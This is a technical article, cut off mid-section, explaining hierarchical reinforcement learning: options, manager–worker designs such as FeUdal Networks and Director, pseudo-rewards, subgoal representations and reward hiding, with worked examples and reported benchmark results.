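# Learned subgoals and auxiliary rewards in hierarchical reinforcement learning

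## Options, managers, workers and pseudo-rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits control of the agent between levels. A higher-level policy picks a subgoal, such as reaching a doorway, and a lower-level policy, or sub-policy, chooses the individual movements to achieve it. Designers usually train the sub-policy on its own reward, which may differ from the reward for the whole task. They hope the hierarchy will help the agent learn long tasks faster, but the sub-policy may become very good at something the task does not need.

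The vocabulary comes largely from three works of the 1990s. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) described a hierarchy of managers that set tasks for the managers below them. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defined the option, a course of action that an agent can choose as if it were a single action. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 1999–2000) presented a way to break a task into subtasks that a programmer defines in advance. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) surveys the work that followed and still finds no settled account of what makes a hierarchy good or which problems call for one.

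### The basic terms

At each time step, the agent observes a state, which describes its situation, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a numerical reward. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process. Task reward, also called extrinsic or environment reward, is the reward the environment gives for the problem the whole agent has to solve. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A flat agent has one policy and no subgoals or options.

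The agent tries to maximise its discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of 0, 0 and 1 over the next three steps, the return is $0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81$. If the reward of 1 came on the fiftieth step, the return would be about 0.006.

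The value function $V(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows its policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and then follows the policy. The advantage of an action, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better it is than the policy's average choice in the same state. If turning left brings a reward of 1 on the third step and turning right brings it on the fifth, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the action values are 0.81 and about 0.66. If the policy turns each way half the time, the state is worth about 0.73, so turning left has an advantage of about +0.08 and turning right about −0.08. Many training methods make actions with a positive advantage more likely.

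### Rewards that come rarely and late

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at the exit of a maze and 0 everywhere else. Until it first reaches the exit, every return is zero, so the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring one action to another. Reaching the exit by chance can take a long time. If the exit is ten moves away and only one of four directions is right at each move, an agent that moves at random gets there in ten moves about once in a million attempts. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) describes training on a reward of this kind as "largely devoid of learning signals".

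After an agent finds the exit once, it still has to learn which earlier moves deserve credit. A common way to learn values is to correct the estimate for each state using the estimate for the state that came next. After the first success, only the last cell before the exit gains a value above zero. On a later visit, the cell before that gains one, and so on back to the start. Dietterich argues that flat methods are inefficient because information about future reward has to travel back along the whole path, which makes learning slow when paths are long. Algorithms that look several steps ahead reduce this delay but don't eliminate it.

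Klissarov and colleagues treat exploration and credit assignment as separate problems, and a hierarchy can help with one more than the other. An agent that commits to walking east for ten steps covers more ground than one that picks a new direction at every step. It may therefore find the reward sooner, even if its value estimates then improve no faster.

### Options and the semi-Markov decision process

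Sutton and colleagues define an option as having three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy that selects actions while it runs, and a termination function that gives the probability of stopping in each state. McGill University's lecture slides *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) give the example of an option that may start when there is no obstacle in front of a robot, has a policy of driving forward, and ends when the robot gets too close to another object. A single action can also be treated as an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose among actions and options together.

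An option can terminate for reasons other than success. A designer may want it to stop after ten steps, which requires a step counter in addition to the current state. Klissarov and colleagues mention that stopping with probability 1/10 in every state gives the same average length without a counter.

Once the options exist, a policy over options chooses one, lets it run until it stops, and chooses again. The long problem becomes a shorter series of decisions that take varying amounts of time. Such a problem is a semi-Markov decision process, and Sutton and colleagues prove that any Markov decision process with a fixed set of options yields one. Ordinary learning rules then carry over almost unchanged. Suppose that the agent starts option $o$ in state $s$, and that the option stops $k$ steps later in state $s'$, after the agent has collected discounted reward $r$. Q-learning, a standard method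 for learning action values, becomes

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma^{k} \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\,\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The rule for single actions has $\gamma$ where this one has $\gamma^k$, because $k$ steps have gone by. Options therefore do not make a distant reward worth more. A journey of forty steps has the same discount whether the agent makes forty choices or four. But with four options of ten steps each, the value at the end needs four updates to reach the start, where a one-step method needs forty.

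Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in a grid of four rooms. Each move succeeds with probability 2/3 and otherwise slips in another direction, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. They gave the agent an accurate model of the grid and eight hallway options, two for each room, which take it from anywhere in the room to one of the two exits. They computed values by repeated sweeps over all the states. With single moves, accurate values spread by one cell per sweep, so most cells still had a value of zero after two sweeps. With the hallway options and a goal in one of the hallways, two sweeps gave an optimal policy for the whole grid.

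They acknowledge that this goal was favourable because it lay exactly where some of the options end. When they moved it to the middle of a room, planning with hallway options alone could never solve the task. A learning agent with only hallway options still reached the new goal much sooner than a flat agent in the first episodes, but it did worse in the long run because it could only run between hallways and sometimes stumble on the goal. Letting the agent use single moves as well removed the problem, though its lead over the flat agent was smaller than with the goal in a hallway. So even in this small grid, the speed of learning depends on whether the subgoals suit the task, and options that worked exactly as designed could still limit the agent's performance.

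Part of that rigidity comes from running every option to its end. The agent can instead compare the value of continuing with the value of choosing again at each step, and switch when choosing again has the higher value. Sutton and colleagues prove that, if the values are accurate, interrupting options this way does no worse than letting them finish.

### Managers, workers and goal-conditioned policies

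An agent with options picks from a list, whereas in Dayan and Hinton's design each level gives orders to the level below. They divided a maze into quarters, divided the quarters again at each finer level, and assigned a manager to each region. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west at its own scale, or a search inside the present region. The level below used this order as part of the state when making its own choice. It earned reward for carrying out the order whether or not this helped the task, a rule Dayan and Hinton named reward hiding.

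On a 32-by-32 maze, Dayan and Hinton's system started out slower than flat Q-learning because many early moves carried out no order, so the higher levels learned nothing from them. Later it learned to reach the goal much faster. They had made little effort to tune the learning parameters, and they advise care in reading the comparison.

Many later systems keep just two levels, a manager that chooses subgoals and a worker that acts in the environment to reach the current subgoal. The worker needs a goal-conditioned policy, a single network whose actions depend on the goal as well as the state. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) defines this policy as $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, a probability distribution over actions $a$ for each state $s$ and goal $g$.

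A subgoal then works as the name of an option. For the goal "the east hallway", the option may start anywhere, its policy is $\pi(a \mid s, \text{east hallway})$, and it stops when the agent reaches the hallway or a time limit runs out. Eight hallways give eight options. If the manager can specify any position on the map by its coordinates, one network supplies an option for every position, and what it learns about reaching one place can carry over to places nearby. Klissarov and colleagues also list a goal as one kind of "option identifier", alongside an index and a description in natural language.

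Options do not always translate well into subgoals. As Dietterich notes, an option can specify a course of action or an amount of effort without a target state. For example, a robot that drives forward until something blocks it has no particular destination.

### What a pseudo-reward is

A pseudo-reward is a reward defined inside the agent to train a sub-policy. Klissarov and colleagues write it as a function of state and action specific to each option. Other papers call it an option reward, subgoal reward or intrinsic reward. For the hallway options, Sutton and colleagues gave the target hallway a value of +1 and the other hallway and everything outside the room a value of 0. If every move succeeds, a cell two steps from the target is then worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and a cell four steps away about 0.66, so the best sub-policy takes the shortest path.

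They trained all eight options from random moves in a version of the grid with no goal and a task reward of zero everywhere. The learned values came reliably close to the correct ones, so a sub-policy can acquire a skill before the agent has found the task reward. Their definition also counts any task reward that the agent collects along the way, so in a grid where some cells give negative reward, a hallway option would learn to go around them. Under Dayan and Hinton's rule, a worker is rewarded only for doing what its manager asks. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) explains that MAXQ uses the pseudo-reward to train a subtask's policy but does not include it in the subtask's value function.

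Whoever builds such an agent has to decide what the subgoal is, what the sub-policy earns reward for, when it stops, and who or what makes these decisions. In the hallway example, the first three depend on the same place: the hallway is the subgoal, and arriving there both earns the reward and ends the option. A designer can also change one of these without changing the others. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a reward equal to minus the distance between state and goal. With that reward and the same hallway as subgoal, the worker gets guidance long before it arrives, but if the distance is measured in a straight line and a wall stands in the way, the guidance can lead it into a corner. The designer could instead keep both the hallway as subgoal and the reward of +1 on arrival, but stop the option after ten steps. A worker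 that always starts twelve steps from the hallway would then never earn any reward.

Early work left nearly all decisions about subgoals to people. Dietterich requires the programmer to supply the hierarchy and to judge how desirable each ending of a subtask is. Sutton and colleagues took their subgoals as given and left the question of where subgoals come from to others. Klissarov and colleagues describe newer methods as a loop that specifies objectives for the options, trains an option on each, and improves the policy that chooses among them. In their example, a robot identifies grasping as a useful subgoal, defines a reward for holding the object, and trains an option that starts near the object and ends once the robot holds it. The higher-level policy has to learn separately whether grasping helps with the task at hand.

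### Auxiliary tasks that only shape a network

Some agents learn from pseudo-rewards without ever acting on the resulting policies. A well-known early case is UNREAL, which Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, built for 3D mazes and video games. Its main policy learned from the task reward by A3C, at that time a leading method, which runs many copies of the agent and its environment in parallel. Beside it they trained 400 auxiliary policies, each with a pseudo-reward for changing one small patch of the screen image as much as possible. The objective added everything together:

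$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] + \lambda_c \sum_{c} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[R^{(c)}]$$

Here $R$ is the return from the task reward, $R^{(c)}$ is the return from the pseudo-reward for patch $c$, and $\lambda_c$ sets the weight given to the pseudo-rewards. The agent never acted on the patch-changing policies, and training them affected its behaviour only through the neural network layers they shared with the main policy. Jaderberg and colleagues contrast this with options, whose policies an agent uses for acting and planning. They added two other auxiliary tasks, predicting the next reward from recent frames and relearning values from stored experience.

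UNREAL's mean score on 13 levels of the first-person game Labyrinth was 87% of an expert human's, compared with 54% for A3C, and it reached A3C's best score in about a tenth of the steps. Jaderberg and colleagues say UNREAL more than doubled A3C's mean performance, but that description fits the median (45% to 92%) better than the mean. The scores come from the three best runs in a search over training settings, and UNREAL's were achieved with all of its auxiliary tasks, not pixel control alone.

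A badly chosen pseudo-reward can send an agent with options to the wrong place. An auxiliary task can't do that directly, since its policy never acts, but it can still do harm through the shared layers. Jaderberg and colleagues compared learning to change the pixels with two simpler tasks on three Labyrinth levels. Learning to change the pixels worked best, followed by predicting how they would change. The other task, reconstructing the input image, sped up learning at first but left the agent with lower final scores than plain A3C. The researchers hypothesize that reconstruction puts too much weight on parts of the image irrelevant to reward, while the objects that bring reward rarely appear.

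## Choosing the form a subgoal takes

Sutton and colleagues could list their subgoals one by one because the four-room grid had only eight hallway options. A manager that sets its own subgoals needs a way to specify many more, and the form it uses affects both levels of the hierarchy. A smaller space of subgoals is easier for the manager to search, but if the space leaves out something that matters for the task, the manager can't set a subgoal for it.

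Suppose a robot's next subgoal is a kitchen door. The manager could specify it in at least five ways:

| Form of subgoal | What the manager might output |
|---|---|
| Target state | The full camera image and joint angles of the robot at the door |
| Change in some state variables | 3 metres east, 4 metres north |
| Direction in a learned representation | (0.6, 0.8), in a space whose axes have no fixed meaning |
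| Discrete code | Eight symbols, from which a network reconstructs a state |
| Sentence | "Go to the kitchen door" |

A subgoal written as a sentence is the easiest for a person to understand. Klissarov and colleagues give the example "reach the stairs". But the agent then needs a way to judge whether the worker has done what the sentence describes. With the other four forms, a distance or an angle can serve as the pseudo-reward.

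### Target states and changes in state variables

When a subgoal is a target state, the manager can specify anything the agent can observe. If the agent observes through a camera, though, the manager has to produce an entire image, and even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. Many of them may be irrelevant to the task, but the worker still loses reward for failing to match them.

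The target may also be too far away for the worker to reach. *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a manager limited to subgoals near the current state. The system performed much better with this limit than without it in every task. A learned estimate of which states are near each other worked about as well as perfect information from the environment.

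The manager can instead set a subgoal as a change in a few variables. "Three metres east" makes sense in any room and takes only a couple of numbers to specify. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum et al., 2018) takes this approach with HIRO, whose manager sets desired changes in the position of a simulated robot and its limbs. The worker gets useful rewards from the start, because no network has to learn the subgoal space first.

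This only works if the agent observes suitable variables. *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that HIRO performed poorly when the robot had simulated laser range readings but no coordinates, and that it needed the true location to succeed. A target change in the laser readings is a poor substitute for a target movement across the map. The paper proposes a competing method, but it tested HIRO with the published code.

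### FeUdal Networks: directions in a learned space

If nobody can supply good variables, the agent can try to learn them. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, revived Dayan and Hinton's design with deep neural networks. In their system, FuN, the manager turns each image into a latent state $s_t$, a vector of learned features, and then outputs a goal $g_t$, a unit vector in the same space that represents a direction of change. They chose directions because a worker can shift the state in some direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many places, as swimming up for air is in the submarine game Seaquest.

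The worker's pseudo-reward measures how well the recent changes in the latent state match the goals of the last $c$ steps, with $c = 10$ in the experiments:

$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\left(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In an example with $c = 2$ and a two-dimensional latent state, the goal is (1, 0) at both steps, and the state moves from (0, 0) to (0, 4) and then to (3, 4). Over the last step the state changed by (3, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with the goal. Over the last two steps it changed by (3, 4), a vector of length 5, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. The pseudo-reward is the average of the two cosines, 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if every movement had been a tenth as long, because the goal specifies only a direction and not how far to go.

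To choose an action, the worker adds up the recent goals, compresses the sum into 16 numbers and combines them with its own output. The compression has no constant term, which prevents the worker from learning to act independently of the manager's goals. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained the worker on both the task reward and the pseudo-reward instead of adopting reward hiding. The worker maximises $R_t + \alpha R^I_t$, where $R_t$ is the return from the task reward, $R^I_t$ is the return from the pseudo-reward, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1.

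The manager learns from the task reward alone, by the update

$$\nabla g_t = A^M_t \,\nabla_\theta \cos\left(s_{t+c} - s_t,\; g_t(\theta)\right)$$

where $A^M_t$ is the manager's advantage and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. Suppose the goal was (1, 0) but the state moved by (3, 4) over the next ten steps. If the return was higher than expected, the goal turns towards (0.6, 0.8), the direction the state actually took. If it was lower, the goal turns away. The manager thus learns which movements pay off, even when the worker did not follow its order.

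Vezhnevets and colleagues show that this update follows the true gradient of the expected return if the worker's movements scatter around the goal direction in a von Mises–Fisher distribution. The pseudo-reward pushes the worker towards meeting that condition. They chose not to train the whole network as one, with the worker's errors adjusting the goals, because they argue that the goals would then lose their meaning and become ordinary internal variables.

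Vezhnevets and colleagues compared FuN with a flat agent that used an LSTM (a standard memory network) and had about as many parameters. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and traps are lethal, FuN solved the first room in under 200 million observations and later scored up to 2,600 points. The LSTM agent took over 300 million to solve that room, for 400 points, and then made no progress until about 900 million. On Frostbite, the best FuN agent outscored the rest by a factor of seven. FuN also led clearly on Ms. Pacman, Amidar and Gravitar, but it only tied on Hero and Space Invaders, and the LSTM agent won on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. They suggest that Seaquest and Breakout favour short-term play. The curves average the best five of 100 runs with randomly chosen settings, so they show each agent's performance when well tuned.

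"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" also tests memory in four 3D-maze tasks. The learning curves show that FuN learned faster than the LSTM agent and finished with higher reward. In one task, the agent has to find a hidden platform in a pool and then find it again from new starting points. After finding the platform once, FuN searched along a circle of the right radius and reached the platform every time. The LSTM agent kept circling at a roughly fixed radius and did not appear to use its memory.

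Several parts of the design turned out to matter. Scores fell considerably when Vezhnevets and colleagues did any of the following:

- trained the goals through the worker's errors, with no pseudo-reward;
- trained the manager with a standard policy gradient;
- replaced directions with absolute positions.

Training the worker on only the pseudo-reward hurt performance less, but the mixture was still better. FuN also failed badly without the manager's memory network, which updates a different part of its state at each of ten successive steps. That network alone does not explain the results, because a flat agent with the same network generally did worse than both FuN and the ordinary LSTM agent.

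Nachum and colleagues later found that HIRO performed substantially better with goals expressed as raw state variables than with goals in a learned space. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) write in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* that FuN showed no clear benefit over an LSTM. This claim is hard to reconcile with FuN's scores on Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, and they make it as a comment on earlier work, without running a new test. Their stronger objection is that FuN's worker also received the task reward, which makes it unclear how much the manager contributed.

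### Director: discrete codes that decode into states

Hafner and colleagues designed their agent, Director, so that the worker could learn from the pseudo-reward alone. Director first learns a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a state of 1,024 numbers and predicts how the state and the task reward will change. Both policies train on imagined sequences from this model.

Choosing 1,024 numbers at once would be hard for the manager, so an autoencoder learns to compress each state into a short code and reconstruct the state from it. The code has eight symbols with eight possible values each. That allows $8^8$, or about 16.8 million, combinations, but the manager only has to make eight choices among eight values. It picks a new code every eight steps. The decoder turns the code into a full world-model state, which the worker receives as its subgoal. Because the worker receives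 the decoded state and not the code, changes in the code's meaning during training mostly don't affect it.

The worker's pseudo-reward is a modified cosine between the subgoal $g$ and the state it reaches:

$$r_t = \frac{g^{\top} s_{t+1}}{m^2}, \qquad m = \max\left(\lVert g\rVert, \lVert s_{t+1}\rVert\right)$$

For a subgoal of (3, 4), the worker earns a reward of 1 for reaching (3, 4), 0.5 for (6, 8) and 0.1 for (0.3, 0.4). Ordinary cosine similarity would give 1 for all three. Hafner and colleagues rejected it because it encourages the worker to stay near the origin, where the worker can match any direction with a small movement.

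The manager maximises the task reward plus an exploration bonus with a tenth of the weight. The bonus is the autoencoder's squared error in reconstructing the state the agent has reached. This error is larger for new states because the autoencoder trains on past experience. Without the bonus, the worker might keep returning to the states it has practised most.

The main test was a set of four mazes for a simulated four-legged robot with a camera on its body. The robot earned reward only while at the goal. DreamerV2, a flat agent with the same kind of world model, learned only the smallest maze. Plan2Explore, a flat agent with an exploration bonus, made some early progress there but often flipped the robot over. Director learned all four. In a second test, the agent had to step on coloured pads in the right order and earned 10 points only after completing the sequence. Director succeeded with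 three to six pads, while Plan2Explore struggled with five and failed completely with six.

On standard benchmarks, including 55 Atari games and 20 robot-control tasks, Director learned many tasks without giving the worker any task reward. It performed worse than DreamerV2, but the gap closed when the worker also received task reward at half weight. Without task reward, the worker may miss details that the manager's subgoals are too coarse to specify.

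The world model can also turn the manager's subgoals back into images, so a person can inspect them. In a maze, the images showed a coloured wall halfway along, then the reward object. In Crafter, a survival game, they showed an inventory with more wood. In Pong, they showed just a higher number on the score display, and the worker had to learn how to beat its opponent. The images can omit part of a subgoal, however. For example, a picture of a robot leaning forward does not show its speed, which the underlying state may specify.

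Hafner and colleagues list the reasons for Director's success as an open question. When the manager had to choose all 1,024 numbers directly instead of using codes, it did surprisingly well in some environments but failed where rewards were rarer. The exploration bonus was just as important in the robot maze, where Director needed it at the manager's level and did worse if the worker received it too. Plan2Explore measures novelty in a different way, so comparing it with Director does not fully separate the effects of hierarchy and exploration.

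Director's successors have had mixed results. In *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott, 2024), the manager chooses a much shorter vector, and its own world model predicts the state that will follow. This prediction becomes the worker's goal. The agent worked with two levels but did not beat traditional methods on final returns. The main obstacle was that the manager learned to exploit errors in its own model. *DHP* (Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2025) keeps Director's modified cosine but uses it to check whether the worker can reach a subgoal within a fixed number of steps. The manager splits a long path at a midpoint, then keeps splitting the pieces until each one passes the check. The paper reports higher success rates and shorter episodes than earlier methods in a 25-room environment.

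### What a poor subgoal space costs

The team behind HIRO also worked out how much task reward an agent can lose through its subgoal space. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, start from a function $f$ that maps each state to a point in that space. Every $c$ steps the manager picks a point $g$, and the worker follows $\Psi(s,g)$, the behaviour that best achieves it. They compare the best agent of this kind, $\pi^*_{\text{hier}}$, with an agent $\pi^*$ whose manager can pick any $c$-step behaviour whatsoever:

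$$\text{SubOpt}(\Psi) = \sup_{s}\left[V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\pi^*_{\text{hier}}}(s)\right]$$

This is the largest loss of expected return from any starting state. In the simplest case, the manager sets a subgoal at every step and the worker answers with a single action. Let $\varphi(s,a)$ be the subgoal meant to reproduce the effect of action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose that for every state and action

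$$D_{\text{TV}}\big(P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big\|\,P(s' \mid s,\Psi(s,\varphi(s,a)))\big) \le \epsilon$$

where $D_{\text{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Then

$$\text{SubOpt}(\Psi) \le \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R_{\max}\,\epsilon$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The worker does not have to reproduce the action itself, as long as the next state comes out much the same.

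With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 10. If $\epsilon = 0.01$, the agent loses at most 1.8. If $\epsilon = 0.06$, the bound is 10.8, which is more than the agent could lose and is therefore uninformative. If a subgoal space records how far east the robot is but not how far north, steps north and south correspond to the same subgoal. The worker can reproduce at most one of them, so $\epsilon$ is 1 for the other. If the exit is to the north and the worker always goes south, the agent may lose the entire task reward, and training the manager longer will not help.

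When each subgoal lasts $c$ steps, the condition averages the mismatch over the next $c$ steps, with extra weight on the last. The factor in front of $\epsilon$ becomes

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^{c})}$$

For $c = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this factor is about 28, compared with 180 for single steps. The smaller factor doesn't necessarily mean a smaller loss, because a ten-step behaviour is harder to reproduce than one action.

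Nachum and colleagues then turn the condition into a way of learning $f$. A second network predicts, from the current state and the next $c$ actions, where the agent will be in the subgoal space. Training pulls the prediction towards the states that followed and pushes it away from other states in memory. The same bound holds if the resulting model of the future is accurate enough and the worker's pseudo-reward is

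$$\log\frac{\rho(s')}{P_\pi(s' \mid s)} \;-\; D\big(f(s'),\, g\big)$$

Here $s$ is the state in which the manager set the subgoal, and $s'$ is a later state the worker reaches while the subgoal lasts. $D$ is the usual penalty for distance from the subgoal. The logarithm favours a spread of outcomes and states that are common under a reference distribution $\rho$, which in practice is the agent's past experience.

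A trained agent will not fully meet the proof's assumptions. Rewards must depend only on the state, the worker must be optimal for its pseudo-reward, and the manager must be optimal given that worker. The mismatch must also be small for every state and every behaviour, but training only reduces its average over stored experience. The bound does not apply to how fast either level learns.

Nachum and colleagues compared several subgoal spaces on simulated robots that had to walk through a U-shaped corridor or push blocks. Their benchmark was the robot's true x and y coordinates. Except in tasks with a simple point-shaped robot, only their learned space performed nearly as well after 10 million steps. Most of the alternatives made no progress, including the whole observation, an autoencoder, and a space learned directly from the task reward, the approach they associate with FuN. Their own space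 had just two dimensions, which suits navigation. A space learned in one maze also worked in a reflected maze and in a block-pushing task. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, however, that the policies did not transfer.

Nachum and colleagues attribute the autoencoder's failure to its having to reconstruct everything in the observation, including irrelevant details such as joint velocities. Jaderberg and colleagues suspected a similar problem with reconstruction in UNREAL. Yet Director solved its mazes with subgoals that also come from networks that learn by reconstruction. This may be because its world model also learns to predict rewards and future states, or because its pseudo-reward lets a subgoal ignore a feature by setting it to zero.

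### Learned subgoal spaces in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still looking for the right training signal for the subgoal space. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) uses a graph of states to try to make the space work like a mental map. Plots from the 2,000th to the 6,000th episode show the subgoal space gradually taking on the connections of the state space, but they don't show whether the manager uses this layout to earn more task reward.

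*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) examines HIQL, a two-level method that learns from recorded data. HIQL learns its subgoal representation only by estimating values, then freezes it and uses it to pass subgoals from the manager to the worker. A representation can allow perfect value estimates and still merge subgoals that require different actions from the worker. If one door is five steps to the left and another is five steps to the right, both have the same value, so the network could give them the same representation without any error in its value estimates. The representation would then not tell the worker which way to turn.

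One remedy is to let the two policies' training adjust the representation. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for maze tasks in a hierarchy based on HIQL, but the adjustment improved performance only slightly.

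## Writing the reward for a sub-policy

Even when a manager chooses the subgoals, the designer has to decide how to reward the worker for pursuing them. Suppose a robot's subgoal is the kitchen door, and the shortest route crosses a wet floor where the robot often falls. If the worker is rewarded only for arriving quickly, it learns to cross the wet floor. If falls also reduce its reward, it learns to go around. Either way, it heads for the kitchen door, even when the garden door would suit the rest of the task better.

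The simplest hand-written rewards leave out the task reward. Others include the task reward the worker collects on the way, and some also include an estimate of how useful its final position will be. An agent can also learn its pseudo-rewards from the task reward, but the methods below all start from a hand-written rule.

### Reward hiding

Under Dayan and Hinton's rule of reward hiding, a worker earns its reward only by carrying out its manager's order, even if the order is mistaken. Suppose the manager's goal is to reach an exit to the south, but it orders a move east. The worker earns its reward for going east and earns nothing for going south, even if it reaches the exit.

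This lets the lower levels start learning early, though it looks wasteful. A worker can become good at moving east before the agent has ever found the exit. If its reward depended on the task, it would receive almost none early on, and a successful move east would go unrewarded whenever the manager had chosen the wrong direction. The worker also doesn't need to be able to interpret its orders before training. Dayan and Hinton note that, after learning, an order's meaning is its effect on the choices of the level below.

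"Feudal Reinforcement Learning" combines reward hiding with information hiding. Each manager observes the state only at the scale of its own choices, and a sub-manager does not observe the order its manager has received. Each level therefore has fewer situations to learn about.

In the 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system started slowly but then overtook flat Q-learning because it explored better. Once a high-level manager chose a part of the maze, it could send the agent there with a single large-scale command.

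Dayan and Hinton then moved the goal and saw a similar pattern. The feudal system was slow to stop searching the old location, but after that it explored efficiently because its workers could still navigate the maze, whereas flat Q-learning had learned only how to reach the old goal. In mazes of different sizes, the feudal system's advantage seemed to appear after fewer iterations as the task became more complex.

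This breadth of knowledge requires more learning, because each sub-manager has to learn to carry out every order its manager could give, including orders that are no use for the present task. Dayan and Hinton therefore expect the method to suit environments where the tasks change. They also acknowledge that the division into squares produced some poor moves, such as going north from a cell where south would have been better. A sub-manager could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager if it knew the order its manager had received, but giving every level that information would make each level's problem as large as the whole problem.

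Dayan and Hinton consider it a more serious problem that a manager that observes only which quarter of the maze the agent is in may lack the information that determines what happens next. If a barrier runs through the quarter, an order to go east may succeed from one side and fail from the other, and the manager cannot distinguish the two cases. They warn that this can make a task impossible to solve. Dietterich adds that their algorithm does not converge to any well-defined optimal policy.

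### Reward hiding in a team

It's hard to see what reward hiding adds beyond the hierarchy itself when only one worker acts at a time. Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, tested reward hiding on teams, where agents usually all receive the same task reward. In their first task, a listener has to move to one of several landmarks, but only a speaker, which cannot move, can see which one is the target. The task reward is minus the listener's distance from the target.

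In Ahilan and Dayan's system, FMH, the speaker acts as manager and receives the task reward. Each of its messages stands for a landmark, and the listener's reward is the negative of its distance from that landmark, even if the landmark is the wrong one. They compared FMH with two systems in which both agents received the task reward. DDPG trains each agent separately with the same learning algorithm that FMH uses. MADDPG trains the agents with access to every agent's observations and actions.

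These are the mean rewards per episode at the end of 100,000 training episodes, where values closer to zero are better:

| Listeners | Landmarks | FMH | MADDPG | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 |

With one listener and three or six landmarks, MADDPG did at least as well as FMH, and with three landmarks it also converged in less than half the training time. FMH overtook MADDPG as the number of landmarks or listeners grew. With ten listeners and six landmarks, both shared-reward systems scored below −18.95, which is what a policy gets by simply moving to the middle of the landmarks. In a team of ten, a shared reward depends mostly on what the other nine listeners do, so each listener gets little information about its own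 choices. FMH gives each listener a reward that depends on its own position.

The change of reward explains only part of the result. Ahilan and Dayan trained the listener for 10,000 episodes before training the speaker, and they made the speaker repeat each message for eight steps in a 25-step episode. In the task with twelve landmarks, FMH still beat both alternatives without the early training. Without the repetition, though, it performed only about as well as MADDPG, because an untrained speaker that changes its message at every step never gives the listener time to reach a landmark. Repeating messages did not help MADDPG.

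FMH also had an advantage because its designers fixed the meaning of each message when they wrote the listener's reward, whereas the agents in the other two systems had to develop a shared code themselves. This may explain some of the gain, and Ahilan and Dayan say their result depends on having an adequate set of subgoals to choose from.

In their second task, three listeners had to cover three targets among six landmarks without bumping into each other. The workers earned their subgoal rewards minus a penalty for collisions, while the manager's reward left collisions out. Ahilan and Dayan acknowledge that this made reward hiding incomplete. FMH covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG by the end of an episode, and the other systems had over four times as many collisions as FMH. Penalizing the workers is a sensible compromise because they control the movements that cause collisions,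 but the designer has to know in advance which penalties to pass down. FeUdal Networks avoids that choice by mixing the full task reward with the worker's pseudo-reward, though someone still has to set the weight between them.

### MAXQ: task reward on the way, pseudo-reward at the end

In Dietterich's MAXQ method, a sub-policy learns from all the task reward that arrives while it runs, and from a pseudo-reward given only when the subtask ends.

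Dietterich's main example is a taxi in a five-by-five grid that must pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. The reward is −1 for every action, 20 for a delivery, and −10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place. The programmer divides the task into getting the passenger and delivering the passenger, and both use a smaller subtask for driving to a given place. For each subtask, the programmer specifies which actions and smaller subtasks it may use, which states end it, and how desirable each ending is. In practice, Dietterich gave a pseudo-reward of 0 to endings that achieved the subtask's goal and a fixed penalty, such as −100, to all others.

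MAXQ splits the value of a choice into two parts:

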